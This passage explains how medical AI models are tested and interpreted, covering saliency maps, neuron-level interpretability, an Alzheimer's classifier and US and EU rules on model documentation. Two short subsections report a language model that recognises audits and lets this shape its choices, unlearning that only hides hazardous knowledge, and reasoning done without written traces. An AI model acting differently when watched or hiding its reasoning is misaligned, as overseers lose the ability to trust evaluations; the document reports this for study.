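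The fault can also lie in the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a general test of college-level knowledge with pictures, without seeing the pictures. The researchers propose that test designers check for this problem before publishing. The designers would divide the questions into parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in all but one part, and score it on the part left out. If training helps, the wording of the questions must give away some answers.

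On one test of spatial reasoning, this training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points. After the researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess, a text-only score fell from 44.7 to 32.0. The training helped little on MMMU, where GPT-4o did so well, which suggests that GPT-4o relied more on general knowledge than on patterns in the wording. A developer could address much of this problem by printing the score without images next to the ordinary score on the card.

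### Models that recognise a test

Some general-purpose models can also recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

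cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little idea of how recognising a test changes what the model does, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct the reported results. This is a problem for chatbots and AI agents. A sepsis model that turns laboratory values into a score has no means of telling a test from an ordinary shift.

### Testing at the hospital and after launch

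The most direct remedy is for each hospital to test a model on its own patients before anyone acts on the output. Mass General Brigham ran the sepsis model silently for five and a half months. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases by the research definition, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The hospitals could then decide whether that was worth the nurses' time. A silent run also avoids most of the problems with shortcuts and exam questions, because it uses the same scanners, laboratories and record-keeping as real use.

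Many hospitals do not test a model on their own data. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that sold their record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those that built their own models were more likely to run these checks, so the hospitals most dependent on a vendor's figures were among the least likely to check them.

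Small hospitals can take a long time to see enough patients to test a model. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 92 patients with sepsis. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 such patients between them during the study, so each would need about ten months to collect enough. Several hospitals could run the same analysis and combine only the results, as the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did without exchanging patient data. But a combined figure would hide the kind of differences those four systems found, so it is best to pool results from hospitals with similar patients.

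Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alerts, because the alerts affect the outcome. The research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a cautious doctor to order both, a patient who was never in danger may count as a case, and the false alarm may count as correct. But if an alert leads to early treatment and the patient's organs never begin to fail, a useful warning will count as a false alarm.

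Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first of these risks and say that there is no standard solution. They found that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version went live, which is reassuring, but the old version had already been prompting doctors in the same way for years. A hospital could get a clearer answer by switching the alerts on in a few randomly chosen wards at a time and comparing them with the wards that don't have alerts yet. It could also count deaths this way, which neither of the 2026 studies was designed to do.

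## Whether looking inside a network adds what a card lacks

A hospital can learn whether a model helps its patients by switching on the alerts in a few wards at a time. If the results are poor, though, neither the hospital nor the developer who has to repair the model will know which features of the data the network relies on. Researchers search for those features by tracing an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it, or by studying the intermediate numbers the network computes. A card could include their findings if they are sound and someone else can check them.

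### How a saliency map works

A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each part of the input. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.800, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 0.803. The gradient for that pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, or 0.003/0.01 = 0.3. If S(x) is the score for image x, the gradient for pixel i is written ∂S/∂xᵢ. The map colours each pixel according to its gradient. The computer can calculate all the gradients in one pass, using the same method that works out how each weight affects the error during training.

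A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, so it can mislead. For example, a model might score two-pixel images with S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gradients are 3 and 0.5 for every image. If the first pixel is black (0) and the second is white (1), the whole score comes from the second pixel, but the map is brightest at the first. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives 0 and 0.5, which describes this score better. Another variant, integrated gradients, starts from a blank image, gradually brings in the real one and averages the gradients along the way. This helps when a score is already so high that small changes no longer affect it.

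A program with no training can outline lungs, so a map that outlines them can look sensible to a doctor without reflecting any learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps at each step. Once all the weights are random, nothing the network learned is left, so a map that explained its learning should look completely different.

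Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept producing almost the same maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. Plain gradients passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which measures the influence of a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Methods that multiply gradients by pixel values had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values changed entirely, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This can happen because a black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, as in the two-pixel model.

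In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights and labels, and failing them may be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So part of its earlier failure came from the choice of task. According to the paper,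 there is also generally no correct map to compare with.

The comparison with human experts on chest X-rays, which Harvard Medical School described in 2022, is hard to interpret for a related reason. When a map misses a lung lesion that a radiologist can see, a doctor shouldn't use it to find the lesion, but the map may be either wrong or correctly showing that the network relied on something else.

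### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Explanations could still be useful if they helped doctors notice when a model was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

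Two cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did on their own. Six came with a model's predictions, half of them from a standard model and half from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the models changed that figure as follows:

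| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The explanations seem to have recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, but chance could easily account for that. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

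These explanations exposed the bias. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to why someone can't breathe, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned that highlighting a plausible area may give false confidence. In this experiment, clinicians didn't become suspicious even when the highlighted area was irrelevant. But each clinician saw only a few biased cases, and someone who used the model every day might have noticed the bias.

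Newer trials have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of about 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The final 0.8-point gain wasn't statistically significant, and it could also reflect extra practice, because the surgeons always saw the maps last.

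Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 118 people. Participants preferred counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. They reported better understanding and more trust, but they weren't medical experts, and trust helps only when the model is right.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more encouraging result, but all the advice in that study was correct, so anything that made people follow it would improve their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. A good control is to show some clinicians a scrambled explanation without telling them it is scrambled. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control, but with only ten cases.

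### Finding the features a network learned

Even a correct explanation of a network's output for one X-ray would cover only that output. To find out what the network learned in general, researchers study its neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is called its activation. The obvious way to learn what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

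This often failed. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so one neuron takes part in several unrelated patterns. Anthropic (2023) described individual neurons as unnatural units for human understanding, and much of the field turned to a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

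A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a long list. If a is the set of activations in one layer, it finds an approximation

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons might have 16,000 features, with only a few dozen nonzero for any one input. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs for which it is strongest.

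An autoencoder's list of features may omit much of what a language model needs to predict text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum post that when researchers replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect such cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" linked to the emotions in the pictures because they hadn't corrected for the number of statistical tests. Méloux and colleagues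 want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to say how uncertain it is.

It also matters whether the network uses the feature. Both of the pneumonia networks discussed earlier might have a feature that is active whenever an X-ray carries the scanner mark, network A because the mark is part of the picture and network B because it bases its decisions on the mark. To tell them apart, a researcher can set the feature to zero and rerun the network. B would stop flagging marked images, while A's results would stay the same. Méloux and colleagues list even some causal analyses among the methods that have gone wrong on random networks, so a careful researcher would also set other features of similar strength to zero, to check that they don't have the same effect.

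### The return to single neurons

Some researchers now think the field abandoned neurons as a unit of analysis too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as concisely as sparse autoencoder features do. Explaining a network through its neurons also avoids the errors that an autoencoder adds.

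Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but so does the definition of a job. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as a single job that grew, and acknowledges that the 90% depends on such choices.

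In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "American places" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

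Some neurons mix concepts, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. One that responds to Colorado also responds, though rarely, to tornadoes. A card listing it as "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time but would leave out the response to tornadoes.

Anthropic has published similar findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a model's output, not only what makes it fire. One neuron they describe fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and Saint John, the Gospel writer. Its effect on the output explains the connection, since it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the evidence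 is partly causal.

Reading neurons one by one is still far from explaining a model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one part of its model untouched, and when inneratom-ai counted that part, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

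The largest Gemma 3 model has roughly 1.3 million neurons, and so about 2.6 million halves. If Cammarata's percentages also held for that model, between 50,000 and 100,000 halves would remain unexplained, and any of them could belong to a shortcut. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next. Even if it holds up, a list of what each neuron does wouldn't show how the network combines them, which is also part of what it learned.

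### An Alzheimer's test that relied on DNA length

Researchers can find the particular features they look for in a network without explaining the whole network. The biotechnology company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. The company's researchers trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. They had samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

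A complete card for this classifier would list its inputs (DNA and methylation), the number of patients and the test results. A specialist reading it would probably have guessed that the classifier relied on methylation, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation but not to the length of DNA fragments. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the classifier relied largely on fragment length.

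Goodfire's researchers first trained small models, called probes, to recover particular facts from Pleiades's activations. The probes easily recovered both methylation and fragment length. This showed only that the activations contained the information, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

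To test whether fragment length could predict the disease by itself, they built a much simpler model. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training patients. They built comparable models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, and tried them all on 25 people from a separate study:

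| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are very wide, so fragment length may not be the better guide. The experiment also doesn't prove that Pleiades uses length as the autoencoder suggested, because it tests a new model. A more direct test would have been to switch off the nine features and see whether the original diagnoses changed, but Goodfire doesn't describe doing this. Still, the simple model is the kind Rudin recommends, and a card could print all 11 of its inputs and their weights.

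Goodfire also acknowledges that it can't tell whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the researchers collected the data. For instance, handling the patients' blood differently from the healthy volunteers' might have changed the fragments. The combined model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general, but it could still be detecting a difference in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected.

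So the examination couldn't show whether the classifier had found a sign of disease or a shortcut, but it showed what to check. A hospital that read "relies mainly on fragment length" could ask how each group's blood was stored, or compare samples that its own laboratory had processed in different ways. According to Goodfire's account of the project, Prima Mente similarly wanted to narrow down the signals it would have to confirm in the laboratory on the way to FDA approval.

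### Hidden knowledge and hidden reasoning

Examining a language model's internals can also show that a good test result is misleading. Developers sometimes train a finished model to remove dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, and then check that it does worse on a test of that knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A card could therefore list an accurate low score while the knowledge was still in the weights, where someone might be able to recover it.

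Shone and Dunlap also compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. Other researchers had planted those behaviours, whereas an auditor in a real audit wouldn't know in advance that there was something to find. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples, so understanding the network may not be worth the trouble if a developer only wants to block such text.

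Anthropic's system cards already include internal findings. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the company's behaviour audits, and a judge model scored the evidence that recognising a test had affected a choice from 1 to 10, as cheema explains. The 43% given earlier is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A model may recognise a test without writing anything that shows it, so a card based only on outputs would miss some cases.

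The 43% is a useful warning, but it rests on a judge's reading of the evidence. To measure how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, researchers would have to suppress the internal signs of it and run the same scenarios again. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes the question more pressing, because people who read only the written reasoning will see less of how the model reached its answer.

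Lindsey also writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts, now puts more of its effort into monitoring models and investigating particular incidents. Lindsey's reason is that safety work is needed now, not that the original aim has failed. But developers who want to attach a complete list of what a network learned to its card will probably have to wait longer.

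### What a card could report today

The most useful entry would name a feature and report how the outputs changed when someone altered it. At the first hospital in the earlier example, network B flagged 260 X-rays, all with the scanner mark. Erasing the mark would cancel all 260 warnings but leave network A's results unchanged. Either result would fit on one line of a card, and a hospital could repeat the test by editing its own images, without seeing the weights.

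Of the findings so far, the ones that come closest to this standard are those that outsiders can repeat:

| Finding | Did researchers change the feature? | What it covers | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 detectors reacted to printed markers | Yes, by editing X-rays | A few visible features | Anyone who can run the detector on X-rays |
| The Alzheimer's classifier relied on fragment length | Not directly; they used gradients | Nine features behind most of its performance | Someone with the network and the patients' DNA data |
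| Short descriptions predict a neuron's activity | Yes, by replacing activations | Mostly strong activations in one model | Anyone with the open weights and enough computing power |
| Mythos 5.2 let test awareness affect a choice | Not in the audit scores | One kind of internal state, in audit transcripts | Anthropic, or people it gives access to |

Nothing in the table would justify writing "this network uses no shortcuts". A researcher who looks for ten shortcuts and finds none has ruled out at most those ten, and perhaps only in the form the method can detect. An honest entry would therefore list what the researchers looked for as well as what they found. Following Méloux and colleagues, it would also report the uncertainty and whether the same method "found" anything in a network with random weights.

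Checking is hardest for the models that hospitals are most likely to buy. inneratom-ai was able to challenge Goodfire's figures within weeks because the weights were public. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether the findings about neurons apply to companies' unpublished models. A vendor that won't publish its weights could let an independent laboratory run the tests in confidence, and the card could name the laboratory. The card should also name the exact version tested, since a network retrained with a new seed may rely on something else.

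## What the law counts as an adequate explanation

A developer can satisfy at least one official meaning of "explainability" without examining its network. According to a footnote in the California Department of Justice's letter, when the US health department proposed the source attributes in 2023, it used the word for developers' ability to explain in plain language how their models are meant to be used. By that standard, the two pneumonia networks are equally explainable, even though network B relies on the scanner mark, because both developers can truthfully write "helps radiologists find pneumonia on chest X-rays".

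In some laws, "explanation" or a similar term means a description of the model, such as a statement of its intended use. In others it means test results that help a buyer predict errors, and in a few it means the reasons behind one person's result. A company can therefore comply with one legal duty to explain its model and fall far short of another.

### When US law exempts decision software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, the software must meet four criteria:

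1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" instead of relying mainly on them.

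The FDA treats software that fails a criterion as a device, and the developer may have to give the agency evidence that it works. The fourth criterion therefore lets a clinician's own checking replace the agency's. This matters for models that work from the patient's record, but not for a network that reads X-rays, because the first criterion makes such a network a device however well its developer explains it.

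The statute doesn't define "basis". The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain description of how the developer built and tested the product, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
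- for each patient, relevant details and a note of anything missing or unexpected in the input.

A good model card would cover the first three items, which are mostly description. The data and study results help a clinician predict how well the product will work on local patients. The account of the method can be quite general, since the FDA's examples of a "general approach" include statistical modelling and AI techniques. The last item goes beyond a card because it concerns one patient, but its main use is to help the clinician see when to be cautious, such as when a blood test is missing.

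The FDA also says that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is easy when the software follows written rules, but a neural network has none for a doctor to look up. In one of the agency's rule-based examples, a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure lists the practice guidelines it uses and shows which of their criteria the patient meets, so a doctor can check the guidelines and disagree.

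Another example shows where a card might fall short. An imaginary tool suggests what to do after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's written report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons:

- The developer doesn't make clear which information the tool takes from the record or the report.
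- It gives too little detail about the data, such as how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.
- It doesn't tell the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendation.

The developer could fix the first two failings on a card. Fixing the third requires explaining each recommendation, and the FDA doesn't specify how a developer should identify the key variables or show that it has identified the right ones. Apicella and colleagues found that methods for ranking influential inputs can disagree about a single network, so a developer could supply a sensible-looking list that has little to do with how the network reached its output. Because the FDA bases its conclusion on all three failings together, it is unclear whether a tool with excellent documentation but no list of key variables would qualify for the exemption.

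Even so, the exemption gives vendors a reason to keep publishing much of what the source attributes contained, because a vendor that wants to avoid device regulation should still disclose its inputs, data and study results. But vendors decide for themselves, at least at first, whether their products are exempt, and hospitals can start using a product before anyone at the FDA has seen the disclosures.

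### Urgent decisions

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, however good its explanation, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. This bias may lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

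Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in how far ahead a tool predicts. In the first, the tool uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for it, provided it meets the other conditions. In the second, the same tool predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, and the FDA does intend to regulate it, even though the developer could provide the same explanation for both.

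ONC took clinicians' lack of time as a reason to stop requiring the source attributes. The FDA concluded instead that if the clinician can't check the software, someone else should, which protects patients better.

The FDA also lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. This gives some support to ONC's argument in October 2026 that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA. But the guidance isn't binding, so a hospital would still have to find out whether the FDA has authorised its sepsis model. Tools that meet all four criteria remain outside FDA review.

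Authorisation also doesn't mean that a trial has shown benefits to patients. Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, writes in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices. A tool's status as a device should therefore only partly reassure someone who agrees with London that proof matters more than explanation.

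### The FDA's sample model card

The FDA's draft guidance for companies applying to sell AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes a sample model card. The FDA suggests the card as one way to organise the public summary that accompanies most authorisations, but doesn't require a card or prescribe a format.

The completed example is for an invented neural network that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The network analyses a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. These are some of the card's entries:

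| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model architecture | Convolutional neural network |
| Intended users | Healthcare professionals |
| Test data | 25,000 patients in five US health systems |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 84% and 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.3% |
| Known gap | Only 10% of participants were under 40 |
| Local testing | One month of data from each site before full use |
| Monitoring | Automatic calculation of performance every six months |

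This would help a hospital predict how the network will perform, and the month of local testing would help most. The text around the card also gives the percentages as numbers of patients. If 200 of 1,000 people have the disease, the network will correctly flag about 168 of them and wrongly flag about 136 of the other 800.

The completed card, however, has no results by group. These appear elsewhere in the public summary, broken down by race, age, ECG machine and hospital. In the invented data, positive predictive value ranges from 51.4% to 57.9% across the five hospitals. The FDA allows the card to omit these results to avoid repetition, but a reader who sees only the card misses the kind of evidence that Mitchell and colleagues designed cards to provide.

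The list of suggested fields has no entry for the ECG features the network relies on. The nearest is "known biases or failure modes", where a developer could report a shortcut it had already found. The sample card therefore describes the model and helps readers predict its errors but doesn't explain its outputs. The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

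If companies followed the draft, the public summaries would be much better than the ones that averaged 3.3 points out of 17. But the draft is marked as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines the B-list as the documents the agency would publish "as resources permit".

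### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that generate text, images or other content, and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that formal guidance could be several steps away.

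The paper ranks software's risk by how much it does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains a common drug would rank low on both, and one that adjusted an intensive care patient's medication would rank high on both. Developers of riskier products might have to supply more evidence from benchmarks and clinical studies, and monitor the product more closely after launch. The ranking doesn't consider whether an output can be explained, so this approach is closer than the fourth criterion to the case for relying on tests.

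As Covington points out, the FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if strong monitoring followed. That would bring useful products to patients sooner, but if monitoring took months to detect a failure, patients would be harmed in the meantime.

The paper gives model cards a small role. Many of these devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. That company could voluntarily file information about its model, such as a model card, with the FDA and let device makers refer to the file in their applications. Device makers would still have to test their finished products.

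This is a sensible use of a card, because the company that trained the model knows things about it that a device maker can't easily discover. FDA reviewers would also read the card as part of their job, so the complaint that nobody reads cards wouldn't apply. But a hospital buying the device might never see the file, and a model update could make it outdated. The FDA therefore asked how device makers could use contracts or technical controls to detect and respond to such updates.

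### The nondiscrimination duty on hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The rule that implements it also covers tools that support decisions about patients. According to the California Department of Justice, providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools have inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule also requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

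A hospital can fulfil its duty to identify inputs without knowing how a model combines them. For a sepsis model, it is enough for the vendor to state whether age and sex are inputs. The source attributes included almost exactly this information. After the repeal takes effect, hospitals will still have the duty, but the federal certification rules will no longer require vendors to supply this information. This is the strongest part of California's argument that the repeal moves a burden from developers to hospitals.

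However, a list of inputs wouldn't have revealed the racial bias in the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, or shown that a network was inferring race from X-rays. The general ban on discrimination still applies, so a careful hospital would also compare outcomes by group for tools that don't list race or sex as an input.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

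Neither group has to comply with the main high-risk duties yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

The Act has four duties that people might describe as explaining a model:

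| Duty | Who gets the information | What it covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The organisation using the system | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, results for particular groups, how to interpret outputs | Description and prediction |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Regulators | Design, general logic, training data, tests | Description and prediction |
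| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Regulators on request, and companies building on the model | Architecture, uses, training process and data | Mostly description |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | The person affected | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Explanation of a decision |

The instructions for use are the document closest to a model card. They must also include information that helps users interpret the output and, "where applicable", describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining it. Because of that qualification, a developer whose network produces only a score seems to have nothing to report about this ability, but must still help users interpret the score. The developer could state, for example, that about half of the patients who score above 80 turn out to be ill,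 which helps users with prediction.

The technical documentation must cover the system's "general logic", its main design choices, what the developer designed it to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. If "parameters" means a network's weights, there are millions of them, and nobody could usefully describe the relevance of each one. If it means inputs, a developer could rank them with the methods that Apicella and colleagues compared, though the same doubts about whether the ranking is right would apply. A regulator might learn more from the documentation than a hospital does, but the requirement to describe the "general logic" doesn't clearly oblige anyone to find out which features the model learned in training.

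The developers of networks A and B could therefore fill in most of these documents identically. Article 10 of the Act is more likely to expose the problem with B, because it requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people and to take account of the setting where the system will be used. A developer that took this seriously might notice the link between the scanner mark and pneumonia. Like much of what worked in the earlier examples, this involves examining the data rather than the network.

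### General-purpose models in Europe and California

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's architecture, size, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training process, training data, computing power and energy use. Some entries are for companies that build products on the model, and others are only for regulators, on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluations and the results.

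The form would help the clinic in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a language model to draft letters to patients. The clinic would learn what the developer built the model to do and could ask better questions about the training data, but it wouldn't learn which habits the model had picked up from that data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. They must publish a report with each new model that includes its intended uses and restrictions on its use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. A developer can put all of this in a system card. The law makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory, but it doesn't require developers to explain what the model learned.

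### The right to an explanation of a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them. The decision must be based on the output of a system listed as high-risk and have legal or similarly serious effects. The person must also believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights.

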